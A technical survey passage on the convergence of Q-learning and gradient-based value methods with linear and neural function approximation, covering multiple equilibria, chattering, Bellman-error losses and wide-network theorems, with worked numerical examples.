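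Occasional exploration gives the agent evidence against its estimates. When it tries action 1 in state 0, the average target is 5.10, far below the estimate of 8.57 and below the 6.56 for action 0. Tabular Q-learning would correct the entry, and the policy would change. But here the two common state-action pairs almost completely determine the two weights. When the agent acts randomly 0.1% of the time, the rare updates only move the solution from (0, 1) to (0.0076, 0.9942).

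### Why identical starts lead to different solutions

Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from the weights (0.5, 0.6), with 5,000 steps per run. About half the runs approached each solution. They chose the starting point to produce this split, so the result does not measure how often Q-learning goes wrong in general.

At that starting point, the estimates for the two actions in state 0 are 6.40 and 6.60, so the agent only slightly favours the wrong action. Mehta and Meyn count two solutions, but their matrices also give a third, unstable one at about (0.51, 0.59), very close to where the runs began. Random differences in the first samples can therefore push a run towards either of the other two. Mehta and Meyn suggest running the algorithm several times, measuring the cost of each policy, and keeping the best.

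When the data came from purely random actions, the wrong solution disappeared, and the mean dynamics led to (1, 0) from every starting point. If the targets are forced to follow the wrong policy, the only weights that solve the equation are about (1.20, 0.21). But the greedy policy for those weights is the optimal one, so they are not a solution for Q-learning, whose targets follow the greedy policy.

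Mehta and Meyn report that no theory explains why random data worked here. Random data are not a general remedy, since they made the correct solution unstable in the earlier one-state example with rewards of −8 and 2. Lim and Lee give a two-state example with γ = 0.99 in which Q-learning has two solutions under a fixed data-collecting policy. The greedy policy for one solution is optimal, with a return of about 45 from the first state. The greedy policy for the other has a return of about −47. Q-learning converges to the bad solution if it starts nearby, but the good solution is unstable because the Jacobian there has a positive trace.

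### Solutions that appear as exploration increases

The exploration rate can change the number of solutions as well as their positions. Another example by Lim and Lee has one state and two actions, with features 0.5 and 1 for actions 1 and 2, negative rewards for both, and γ = 0.99. Here ε is the probability of taking the non-greedy action.

There is always one stable solution at a negative weight, where action 1 is greedy. When ε rises above about 0.04, a second solution appears at a positive weight, where action 2 is greedy. If action 2 has the higher reward, only the second solution gives the optimal policy, but it is unstable.

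For example, with rewards of −0.78 and −0.1 and ε = 0.1, the solutions are about −6.8 and 8.3. A weight that starts below 8.3 converges to −6.8, where the agent prefers the worse action. A weight that starts above 8.3 grows without limit, although the agent's greedy action remains optimal. More exploration created the solution at 8.3, which has the right policy, but Q-learning cannot settle there.

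### Chattering between policies

An agent can also fail to settle on any policy. Geoffrey Gordon gave an example in 1996 using Sarsa, an on-policy method. The agent chooses between an upper path, worth 2, and a lower path, worth 1. The states that follow the two choices share one weight, so the agent must give them the same value.

While the agent prefers the upper path, this shared value moves towards 2 − ε, where ε is again the probability of the non-greedy action. The estimates for both paths approach the same number, so a random dip can make the upper path look worse. Once the agent prefers the lower path, the shared value starts to fall. The estimate for the lower path falls faster because the agent now updates it more often, so the agent soon switches back. This repeated switching is called chattering.

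*Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) attributes chattering to the policy's sensitivity to the estimates. A slight change in the estimates can change the agent's behaviour a lot, and the new behaviour produces quite different estimates.

Q-learning's chattering need not lead to divergence. Gordon (2000) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of one-step Sarsa always end up in a bounded region. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) added a convergence rate in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, for a version that projects the weights back into a ball. If the rewards are not too large, the region the weights reach is much smaller than the ball. Unlike Melo and colleagues' convergence theorem for Sarsa, this result holds however sharply the policy responds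 to the estimates. But a bound on the weights gives little information about how good the policies in the region are, which Sutton listed as an open question in 1999.

### Following the dynamics across a jump

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, analyse chattering by dividing the space of weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the ε-greedy policy is constant and the expected update is a linear function of the weights. The policy and the update both change abruptly at the boundaries between regions.

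A one-weight example by Lim and Lee shows why an ordinary differential equation is not enough. It has one state and two actions, with features 0.45 and 0.79 and rewards 0.5 and −0.78. The agent takes the non-greedy action with probability ε = 0.1. The expected update is −0.53 when the weight is just above zero, where the worse action is greedy, and +0.14 when it is just below zero, where the better action is greedy. Both updates move the weight towards zero, but neither update is zero there, so the projected equation has no solution.

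Gopalan and Thoppe replace the differential equation with a differential inclusion, which allows the weights to move along any weighted average of the directions on the two sides of a boundary. In the example, this average is zero if the weight is positive 21% of the time, so the weight converges to zero while the policy keeps switching. A resting point like this on a boundary is called a sliding mode. The agent takes the better action 73% of the time and earns a reward of about 0.16 per step. If it always treated the better action as greedy, it would earn 0.37.

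This sliding mode exists only if ε is below about 0.27. Between 0.27 and 0.73 there is one ordinary solution, and above 0.73 there are two. The upper threshold matters little in practice, because an agent with ε above 0.5 usually avoids the action it rates highest.

For Gordon's example, Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that shrinking step sizes also make all three weights converge to the same value, between 1 + ε and 2 − ε. This value would differ between runs, and the greedy policy could keep oscillating even though the weights converge.

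Their theorem covers Q-learning and Sarsa with linear features and the usual step sizes. It assumes independent samples from the long-run distribution of the current ε-greedy policy, as an idealised replay buffer would supply. It also requires the matrix that multiplies −θ in each region's update to be positive definite, which keeps the weights bounded. Sarsa always meets this condition, but Q-learning may not. When the condition holds, the weights converge to a set in which the differential inclusion can keep them forever. This set may be a single solution, a sliding mode or something more complicated. If the condition fails, the weights still converge to such a set in every run where they stay bounded.

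Gopalan and Thoppe show that when Q-values are stored in a table, the only such set is Q*. The updates still jump wherever the greedy policy changes, but on both sides of every such boundary they reduce the largest error.

With two features, which policies the algorithm ends up with can depend on chance. Gopalan and Thoppe ran a DQN-style algorithm, with a replay buffer and a target network, on a problem with two states and two actions. The features could represent Q* exactly, and the initial policy was close to optimal. Of three runs from the same initial weights, one reached the optimal policy, one reached a suboptimal policy, and one kept oscillating between two other suboptimal policies. In their analysis of a simplified version, without the buffer and target network, the first two outcomes correspond to different stable solutions and the third to a sliding mode. At the second solution,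 the agent takes action 2 in both states, for a return of 0.39 from the first state instead of 2.58. In a different problem, every starting point led to the worst of the four deterministic policies.

### The same failures without bootstrapping

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) reproduces these outcomes without bootstrapping or off-policy data, so they don't require the full deadly triad. The paper's algorithm fits the true values of the current policy on the states that policy visits, then switches to the greedy policy for the fitted values, and repeats.

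The agent chooses a left or right path, each with two further states. The first state on each path shares a value with the second state on the other path. In all three versions, the right path is worth 2 and the left path 0, and only the order of the rewards differs.

| Rewards on the left | Rewards on the right | Estimates for left and right, after going left | Estimates for left and right, after going right | Result |
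|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | −1, then 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Switches every round |
| 1, then −1 | 3, then −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps whichever path it starts with |
| 1, then −1 | −1, then 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends up going left |

In each case, the estimates are exact for the path the agent has just taken. The estimate for the other path comes only from shared weights, and the agent uses it to decide whether to switch. In the last version, the agent therefore chooses the worse path whatever policy it starts with, even though the weights can represent the values along the better path exactly.

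Young and Sutton prove that the same policies are fixed points of approximate value iteration, which does bootstrap, and they report similar behaviour with neural networks. Removing bootstrapping can prevent the estimates from diverging, but it does not ensure that an agent learning from its own policy's data will find the best policy.

### An asymptotic theorem for networks

Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Deep Q-Learning*, study where the weights of an ordinary nonlinear network can end up. Their main analysis covers Q-learning without a target network or replay buffer, and they then extend it to replay. They assume the following:

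- The step sizes decrease and meet the same two conditions as in the tabular theorem.
- The network's weights and the states the agent visits stay bounded with probability 1.
- Rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state.
- The activation functions are twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU.

The second assumption is the strongest, because it rules out divergence in advance. No finite training run can show that the weights will stay bounded forever, although Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier describe their assumptions as practical and verifiable. The tamed Gibbs policy guarantees bounded weights for linear features, but Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier offer no equivalent guarantee for neural networks.

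Under their theorem, the weights approach a limit θ∞ at which the average update is zero. The average is over μ∞, a limiting distribution of the state-action pairs seen late in training. The distribution of states in μ∞ is stationary, meaning that if the agent starts from it and takes actions in the proportions given by μ∞, the next state has the same distribution. There may be several such distributions, and the course of training determines which one arises.

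The proof relies on the false claim that any path that stays in a bounded set must converge to an equilibrium. A point moving around a circle, for example, stays bounded but never converges. The argument does support the conclusion that if the weights and the data distribution both converge, the average update under the limiting distribution is zero.

### Is the limit a minimum of the Bellman loss?

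Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier interpret θ∞ as a local minimiser of the average squared Bellman error. This does not follow, because they analyse the semi-gradient update, and a zero semi-gradient does not imply a zero gradient of the loss.

A stable equilibrium of Q-learning need not be even a local minimum of the mean-square Bellman error, as the earlier one-state example with features 1 and 2 shows. With γ = 0.8, both rewards equal to 1 and actions chosen by coin toss, Q-learning converges to θ = 15. The estimates there are 15 and 30, and the target for both actions is 1 + 0.8 × 30 = 25. The errors are 10 and −5, so the average update is proportional to 10 × 1 − 5 × 2 = 0. The mean-square Bellman error is (100 + 25)/2 = 62.5, and reducing θ lowers it all the way to θ = 0, where it is 1.

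The weight 15 does minimise a different loss, the squared distance to a target held fixed at 25. For a network, a zero average update means that the weights are a stationary point of a regression loss whose targets are computed from those same weights and then held fixed. The equilibrium may still be unstable, one of several, or far from Q*.

The limiting distribution μ∞ can still help identify where a trained network may be wrong. If the agent rarely takes the best action in some states, μ∞ gives that action little weight, and the estimate of its value can stay poor. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier suggest estimating μ∞ to find these gaps and retraining the network. Mehta and Meyn's example shows a limit to this approach. At the wrong solution, action 1 is rare in state 0, but at the correct solution action 0 is just as rare there. The agent would have to try the rare action and act on the result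 to find out which solution it had reached.

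## Do methods that descend a fixed objective reach more than a local optimum?

Methods that descend a fixed objective do not generally reach more than a local optimum. They minimize a loss that measures how badly the estimates violate the Bellman equation, whereas Q-learning has no fixed loss to minimize. They converge even with off-policy data, but the loss is usually not convex when the network is nonlinear or the target contains a maximum, so most theorems guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

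These methods commonly minimize one of two losses. The mean-square Bellman error is the average of (TQ − Q)² over the data. The mean-square projected Bellman error is the average square of only the part of TQ − Q that the features can represent. This second loss is zero exactly where the average semi-gradient update is zero, so minimizing it keeps the solutions of ordinary Q-learning but changes how the weights move towards them.

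### The residual gradient and its second sample

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed descending the mean-square Bellman error directly. The resulting update, the residual gradient, differentiates the target as well as the prediction:

θ ← θ − αδ(γ∇Q′ − ∇Q)

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, Q is the prediction, and Q′ is the estimate for the best next action. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2 and γ = 0.99, a semi-gradient update on state 1 changes θ by +0.98αθ. A residual-gradient update changes it by −0.96αθ, because lowering θ reduces the target faster than the prediction. Updates on state 2 also shrink θ, so θ goes to zero under any data distribution if α is small enough.

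A single sampled next state gives the correct gradient of the squared Bellman error only if transitions are deterministic. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (Kang and Jang, 2025) explains that otherwise the average squared temporal-difference error exceeds the squared Bellman error by γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Minimizing the squared temporal-difference error therefore makes the values of possible next states too similar.

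Suppose a process starts in A and moves to B or C with equal probability. The process then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. Even when a table stores a separate value for each state, minimizing the average squared temporal-difference error gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. Removing this bias requires two independent samples of the next state for the same state and action, one for δ and one for ∇Q′. A simulator can supply both, but recorded data rarely contain them.

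With function approximation, correct gradients can still lead to the same poor values. Suppose two equally common starting states that share a weight replace A, and one always leads to B and the other to C. Every transition is now deterministic, but the mean-square Bellman error itself is smallest when the values are 0.5 for both starting states, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The projected Bellman equation gives the better values of 0.5, 1 and 0. An agent that observes only the features receives the same data in this problem and the original one, so it cannot tell which values minimise the Bellman error.

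### When a small Bellman error accompanies a large value error

If γ = 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 100, each target is too high by 99, which leaves a Bellman error of only 1. Lee and Yang (2026) prove in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* that the largest value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the Euclidean length of the Bellman error. The greedy policy's loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times that length, or 198 times for γ = 0.99.

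When the features are restricted, worse estimates can have a lower Bellman error. In the one-state example with features 1 and 2, γ = 0.9, both rewards equal to 1, and actions chosen by coin toss, both true values are 10.

| θ | Estimates | Bellman errors | Mean-square Bellman error | Mean-square projected Bellman error | Largest value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
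| 6 | 6 and 12 | 5.8 and −0.2 | 16.8 | 2.9 | 4 |

The weight θ = 6 fits the true values best, but both losses have their global minimum at θ = 0. Reaching a global minimum of either loss therefore does not ensure accurate value estimates.

Missing data cause a different problem, because wrong value estimates can then have zero Bellman error. Suppose a table stores the values of two states, all rewards are zero, and the data contain only transitions from state 1 to state 2. If γ = 0.99, estimates of 99 and 100 have zero Bellman error on the data, although both true values are zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes an engine-replacement problem in which the Bellman error is also zero but the value error is large. Lee and Yang cite a 2017 comparison by Geist and colleagues, who found the Bellman error a poor guide to policy quality unless the data match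 the states and actions of an optimal policy.

### Gradient correction with a second set of weights

The projected loss avoids the need for a second next state. For the value of a fixed policy, let φ = ∇V(S), φ′ = ∇V(S′) and C = E[φφᵀ]. The loss is

J(θ) = E[δφ]ᵀ C⁻¹ E[δφ]

With linear features, φ does not depend on θ, and the gradient of δ is γφ′ − φ. Differentiating J gives

−½∇J = E[(φ − γφ′)φᵀ] w, where w = C⁻¹E[δφ]

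Since E[φφᵀ]w = E[δφ], this is the same as

−½∇J = E[δφ] − γE[φ′φᵀ] w

The first term is the semi-gradient update, and the second corrects for the effect of θ on the target. A single transition is not enough to calculate w. But w is also the solution of a regression that predicts δ from φ, so the agent can learn it alongside θ:

w ← w + β(δ − φᵀw)φ

θ ← θ + α[δφ − γφ′(φᵀw)]

The prediction φᵀw uses earlier transitions and replaces the second sample. The step size β must be much larger than α so that w can keep up with changes in θ.

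*A Convergent O(n) Algorithm* (Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei) introduced the first method of this family. *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009) then added TDC, the update above, and GTD2, which samples the earlier formula for the gradient.

In the two-state example with equal data, the average semi-gradient is +0.47θ, which causes the divergence. The second weight settles at 0.188θ, and the correction is −0.558θ. Adding the correction to the semi-gradient gives −0.088θ, so θ shrinks to zero.

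With linear features and a fixed policy, J is a convex quadratic, so every local minimum is global, but the minimum may not be unique. If about 3.9% of the data comes from state 1, the average semi-gradient is zero for every θ. J is then zero everywhere, and the expected update does not change θ.

### What the 2009 theorem guarantees for nonlinear functions

In 2009, Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation*, extended both algorithms to nonlinear functions. The values a network can produce form a curved surface, so they project the Bellman error onto the plane that touches the surface at the current estimates. Because φ now changes with θ, the bracket in the update for θ needs an extra term:

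−(δ − φᵀw) ∇²V(S) w

A program can compute the product ∇²V(S)w in time proportional to the number of parameters, without storing the matrix of second derivatives. The algorithm projects θ back into a bounded set after each update.

The theorem states that θ converges with probability 1 to the set of stable equilibria of gradient descent on J within the bounded set. It assumes the following:

- The policy is fixed, and the sampled states come from a stationary process.
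- Both step sizes meet the conditions of the tabular theorem, and α/β goes to zero.
- The value function is three times continuously differentiable in θ, which excludes ReLU networks.
- C is invertible for every θ in the bounded set.

The last condition is hard for a network to meet. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output, so C is singular. Maei and colleagues say a longer proof can remove this condition.

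It is safest to read the theorem as showing convergence to a stationary point. The published argument shows that the noisy updates follow gradient descent on J, which can stop at a saddle point as well as a local minimum unless the noise pushes θ in every direction. The updates can also stop at the edge of the bounded set. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021) adds finite-time bounds for both independent and Markov chain samples.

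Maei and colleagues tested their two algorithms on the spiral example, where ordinary on-policy learning diverges. In this example, J is proportional to the squared distance between the estimates and their correct values, which are all zero, so descending J moves the estimates back towards zero. Both algorithms converged to the correct values, although the theorem does not apply because the best parameter is infinite.

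### Why a non-convex loss gives no more

Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current parameters. The slope is zero at a local minimum, so the method stops there even if a lower minimum exists elsewhere. With nonlinear functions, the projected loss can also be zero at the worst estimates the function can produce.

Suppose two equally common states each lead back to themselves, with true values 2 and 0. One parameter θ determines the estimates, cos θ and sin θ, which lie on a circle. The best estimates are 1 and 0, at θ = 0, and the worst are −1 and 0, at θ = π. The average semi-gradient is −(1 − γ) sin θ, so semi-gradient learning reaches the best estimates from every start except θ = π. The projected loss is

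J(θ) = 2(1 − γ)² sin²θ

This is zero at both points, and both are stable under gradient descent on J. Half of all starting points lead to the worst estimates. The function is smooth and C is always 1/2, so the example meets the 2009 theorem's conditions on the function.

In this example, the mean-square Bellman error is proportional to 5 − 4 cos θ and has its only minimum at θ = 0. The residual-gradient method finds the best estimates here, whereas gradient descent on the projected loss can stabilize a solution that is unstable under semi-gradient learning.

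### From a fixed policy to control

Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2010) adapted TDC to Q-learning with linear features in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*. Their algorithm, Greedy-GQ, uses the features of the greedy action in the next state as φ′ and requires data from a fixed policy. J is quadratic within each region of weights that shares a greedy policy, but it has kinks where these regions meet and is not convex overall.

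Maei and colleagues prove that the weights stay bounded and converge with probability 1 to the stationary points of J. The proof assumes independent features and an invertible Jacobian for each limiting greedy policy. They prove convergence to local minima only under the extra assumption that the noise reaches every direction. For lack of space, they omit part of the argument for the kinks in J, which matter when the target policy is greedy. Later finite-time analyses of Greedy-GQ bound the size of the gradient, and so bound how quickly the algorithm approaches a stationary point.

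In the one-state example with rewards of −8 and 2 and γ = 0.9, Q-learning with coin-toss data is unstable at the correct weight of 10 and stable at a wrong weight of −1.74. Greedy-GQ's objective J is zero at both weights. Greedy-GQ improves on Q-learning because its average update leads to 10 from any positive start, but it still leads to −1.74 from a negative start. The mean-square Bellman error has only one minimum, at 10, so the residual gradient reaches Q* from every start in this example.

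Lee and Yang study the Bellman error for control with linear features, using exact transition probabilities. Their loss is also piecewise quadratic. At a kink, they find the shortest weighted average of the neighbouring pieces' gradients and step in the opposite direction. Every limit point of this method is stationary in the generalised sense that some weighted average of the neighbouring gradients is zero.

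They also analyse a soft version, which replaces the maximum with λ ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where the temperature λ is a positive constant. This removes the kinks, and ordinary gradient descent with a small enough constant step drives the gradient to zero.

With a table, both versions reach the global minimum because the gradient is an invertible matrix times the Bellman error, so it can be zero only if the Bellman error is zero. With fewer features than state-action pairs, the gradient can be zero even when the Bellman error is not. The soft version's minimum also differs from Q*. With four actions, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, its values can be up to 13.7 too high.

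### What it takes to reach a global minimum

The soft loss also has a form that needs only one next state per sample. For any number x, the largest value of 2hx − h² over all h is x², reached at h = x. The mean-square Bellman error is therefore

max over h of E[2h(S,A)δ − h(S,A)²]

where h is a second function that learns to predict δ. Learning becomes a saddle-point problem, in which the agent adjusts Q to lower the expression and h to raise it. If h can only take the form φᵀw, the maximum is the projected loss, and the alternating updates are those of GTD2. A richer h brings the loss closer to the full Bellman error.

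Bo Dai and colleagues used this idea in SBEED (2018), a method for soft control with nonlinear functions. It is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point. Kang and Jang note that SBEED's statistical bound, which shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, assumes that the saddle-point problem is solved exactly.

Kang and Jang obtain a global result by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. A zero gradient then implies a global minimum, even if the loss is not convex. With n independent transitions and T gradient steps, the excess loss is of order 1/n + 1/T. They also assume related conditions on the second function. That function must be able to represent the average next-state value, or the agent minimises a different loss. Earlier work derives the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition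 for sufficiently wide networks near their initial weights. The function learned at the global minimum equals the soft version of Q* only if the network can represent it and the data cover all state-action pairs.

Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates*, analyse TDC for a fixed policy and a two-layer network whose final layer learns faster than its hidden layer. They project onto the final layer's features instead of the tangent plane. They define the loss for each set of hidden weights as the lowest that the final layer can achieve. Their bound on the squared gradient of this loss shrinks at a rate of k^(−2/5), where k is the number of steps.

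We can conclude little about the hidden layer from this result. Because the data are on-policy, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem implies that the final layer can reduce the projected error to zero for any independent features. So if the permitted range of final weights is large enough, every setting of the hidden weights that gives independent features is a global minimum, however poor those features are.

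| Result | Problem | Loss | Proven limit | What a stronger claim requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maei and colleagues, nonlinear TDC and GTD2 | Fixed policy, smooth functions | Projected | Stationary point | Noise in every direction, for a local minimum |
| Maei and colleagues, Greedy-GQ | Control, linear | Projected | Stationary point | Noise in every direction, for a local minimum |
| Lee and Yang | Control, linear, known model | Bellman, ordinary or soft | Stationary point | A table, for the global minimum |
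| SBEED | Soft control, nonlinear | Soft Bellman | Stationary point | An exact solver, for the global minimum |
| Kang and Jang | Soft control, nonlinear | Soft Bellman | Global minimum | Already assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition |
| Zeng and colleagues | Fixed policy, two-layer network | Projected onto final-layer features | Stationary point | Often global already, but with arbitrary hidden weights |

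### Two minima although Q* is representable

The Bellman error can have a wrong minimum even when the approximator can represent Q*. Mehta and Meyn applied the residual gradient to their two-weight example, where ordinary Q-learning has both a correct and a wrong stable equilibrium. Under the near-greedy tamed Gibbs policy, the mean-square Bellman error also has two local minima.

The data are again the cause, because the agent rarely tries the only two state-action pairs with nonzero Bellman errors at the wrong weights, (0, 1). Those errors are −3.47 and 1.51. If the agent explores 0.1% of the time, choosing both actions equally often when it does, the mean-square Bellman error at (0, 1) is only about 0.0025. With purely random data, it would be about 3.6. Mehta and Meyn found that random data left only the correct solution, as with ordinary Q-learning.

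When a near-greedy policy collects the data, the data depend on the weights. The residual gradient omits this dependence, so it is not the exact gradient of a single fixed loss. Mehta and Meyn still prove that the weights stay bounded if exploration is small enough and the policy is close enough to greedy. They also point out that a convergence proof for full-gradient DQN, a deep network trained with the residual gradient, assumes that the network can represent Q* and that there is only one stationary point.

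### Why semi-gradient methods stayed ahead in practice

The residual gradient method can be extremely slow. Suppose two states lead to each other, all rewards are zero and γ = 0.99. If a table stores the value estimates and both start at the same wrong value, value iteration halves the error in 69 sweeps. Gradient descent on half the sum of squared Bellman errors needs about 14,000 steps to do the same, even with a step size of 0.5, which is close to the largest stable one. It is slow because the Bellman error is only 1 − γ times the size of the error in the estimates, and differentiating the target multiplies the update by 1 − γ again.

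Baird also proposed mixing the residual gradient with the semi-gradient. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, updates on state 2 shrink θ about 50 times faster with an equal mixture than with the residual gradient alone. The mixture converges if state 1 supplies less than about two thirds of the data and diverges if it supplies more.

The gradient-correction methods are less slow, but they add a second set of weights and another step size to tune. They also bring little benefit where semi-gradient learning already works. Maei and colleagues compared the methods on 9×9 Go, using 63,303 parameters to estimate the probability of winning under random play. After 5,000 games, TDC predicted the results about as well as ordinary temporal-difference learning. GTD2 did slightly worse, as did the residual gradient, which used only one next state per update.

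More recent methods rescale the update according to the curvature of the loss to speed up the descent, as the Gauss–Newton method does in regression. On simple classic control problems, they were orders of magnitude faster than the residual gradient and GTD2, with a similar amount of computation per step.

Zeng and colleagues tested a separate learning rate for each layer on four Atari games, but they used ordinary deep Q-learning, which their theory does not cover. Setting the final layer's learning rate 3 to 10 times higher than the others matched or beat a single learning rate on all four games. The gain came from the learning rates alone, since the update was still a semi-gradient.

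## Do very wide networks reach the global optimum?

Theorists have proved that Q-learning with a very wide network approaches the global optimum only of a linearised version of the network. The proofs also need a condition on the data that becomes harder to meet as the network becomes more flexible. Most of them concern the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model in fixed features. For networks that learn their features, the known guarantees are weaker or require heavy regularisation.

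### Why a wide network behaves like a linear model

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

Q(x;W) = (1/√m) Σᵣ bᵣ max(0, Wᵣᵀx)

The input x is a vector of length 1 that describes a state-action pair. Each sign bᵣ is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed. Each weight vector Wᵣ starts as a random vector of length about 1.

Suppose training has to raise the estimate at x by 1. About half the units are active there (Wᵣᵀx is positive). If each active unit's weight vector moves a distance a in the direction that raises the output most, the output rises by (1/√m)(m/2)a, or a√m/2. A distance of 0.02 is enough with 10,000 units, and 0.002 is enough with a million.

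A ReLU unit is linear in its weights unless it switches on or off. After a move of 0.02, only units whose Wᵣᵀx was already within 0.02 of zero can have switched at x. For four-dimensional inputs, that is about 3% of the units. In the network with a million units, it is about 0.3%. If we ignore these few units, the network equals its linearisation:

Q₀(x;W) = (1/√m) Σᵣ bᵣ 1{Wᵣ(0)ᵀx > 0} Wᵣᵀx

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the unit was active at the start and 0 otherwise. Q₀ is linear in W, and its features depend only on the random starting weights. The neural tangent kernel K is therefore almost constant during training, and the arguments for linear Q-learning apply with a small error.

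### A theorem for two-layer networks

Qi Cai and three colleagues use this observation to prove convergence in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*. Their algorithm trains only the hidden weights and adds two steps to ordinary Q-learning. After each update, it projects the weights back into a ball of radius B around their starting point. At the end, it returns the average of the weights from all the updates instead of the final weights.

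The proof is easiest to follow for the value of a fixed policy with on-policy data. Let W* solve the projected Bellman equation for the linearised class, and let eₜ be the mean squared difference between the linearised estimates at Wₜ and at W*. With exact expected updates and step size η,

‖Wₜ₊₁ − W*‖² ≤ ‖Wₜ − W*‖² − [2η(1 − γ) − 8η²] eₜ + (linearisation error)

The factor 1 − γ comes from the same contraction as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof. If η is small, each update reduces the squared distance between the weights and W* by an amount proportional to eₜ, apart from the linearisation error. The squared distance starts at no more than B² and cannot fall below zero, so the average of eₜ over T updates shrinks like 1/T. With sampled transitions, it shrinks like 1/√T.

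For Q-learning, Cai and colleagues bound the expected squared difference between the final estimates and the solution in the linearised class. The bound is of order

B²/√T + B³/√m + B^(5/2)/m^(1/4)

The first term shrinks with more training, and the other two shrink with more units. For a very wide network, the last term shrinks most slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many units.

The radius B limits which functions the network can learn. The feature vector of Q₀ has length about 0.71, so weights inside the ball can change an estimate by at most about 0.71B. If rewards can reach 1 and γ = 0.99, true values can reach 100, which requires B to be about 141. Doubling B requires 1,024 times as many units to keep the last term the same. If the unspecified constant is 1, reducing that term to 1 with B = 141 would take about 3 × 10²¹ units. Nobody claims the bound is tight, so the true requirement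 may be far smaller, but the bound does not cover networks of a realistic size.

The projection also keeps the weights bounded by construction, so the theorem does not show that training would be stable without it. DQN neither projects its weights nor averages them. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses both steps in its proof for on-policy evaluation when the agent cannot observe the full state.

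### Deep networks and data from one trajectory

*A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) extends the result to ReLU networks with any number of layers, all of which are trained. It also uses data from a single trajectory, whereas the two-layer proof uses independent samples in its main analysis. The analysis assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy under which the distribution of states approaches its long-run limit geometrically fast.

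For a network with m units per layer, the average squared error over T updates is at most of order 1/√T + 1/m^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the second term requires 64 times as many units per layer. The algorithm projects the weights into a ball around their starting point. Because the bound is on the average error during training, it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy after the last update.

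### What the assumption about greedy actions requires

Both Q-learning theorems need the greedy action in the next state to be distributed much like the actions in the data. Cai and colleagues express this as a condition on every pair of functions Q₁ and Q₂ in the linearised class, for some constant ν > 0:

E[(Q₁(S,A) − Q₂(S,A))²] ≥ (γ + ν)² E[(maxₐ Q₁(S,a) − maxₐ Q₂(S,a))²]

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the functions in the data-weighted norm. The data are stationary, so the next state has the same distribution as S. Applying the Bellman operator T therefore gives

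‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ √E[(maxₐ Q₁(S,a) − maxₐ Q₂(S,a))²] ≤ [γ/(γ + ν)] ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The factor γ/(γ + ν) is below 1, and projection cannot increase the distance, so ΠT is a contraction, as it is for on-policy value estimation. The assumption removes the off-policy part of the deadly triad. In the earlier one-state example with an ε-greedy agent, two Q-functions were 0.89 apart in this norm and their maxima differed by 3. With γ = 0.9, the condition would require the Q-functions to be more than 2.7 apart.

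Xu and Gu use a slightly stronger condition, close to the one Melo and colleagues used for linear features. Xu and Gu write it as a strict matrix inequality, which no ReLU network can satisfy. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so both matrices in the inequality are zero in some direction. Their proof works with the non-strict version.

A flexible network makes the condition hard to meet. Suppose the network can change its estimate for one state-action pair without changing any others, and can make any action in that state greedy. Take two functions it can represent that differ by 1 on a single pair (s,a), where a is greedy under both. The condition then requires the agent to choose a in s with probability at least (γ + ν)². This has to hold for all K actions, whose probabilities add up to 1, so γ must be below 1/√K. The limit is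 0.71 with two actions and 0.24 with the 18 actions of an Atari controller.

An agent that stays close to one greedy policy does not satisfy the condition, because its data have to suit every greedy policy that the class can produce. The condition can hold for γ near 1 if training changes the estimates for all actions in a state by similar amounts, or if the ball is too small for greedy actions to change much. Both severely restrict what the network can learn. Cai and colleagues call the assumption strong, but knew of no weaker one in earlier work, even for linear Q-learning.

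### What "global optimum" means in these theorems

The loss in these theorems is the mean-square projected Bellman error, with the projection onto the linearised class. Its global optimum is therefore the same kind of point that linear Q-learning converges to. This point equals Q* only if the linearised class contains Q*, and otherwise it can give a poor policy, as in the two-state example with a shared weight.

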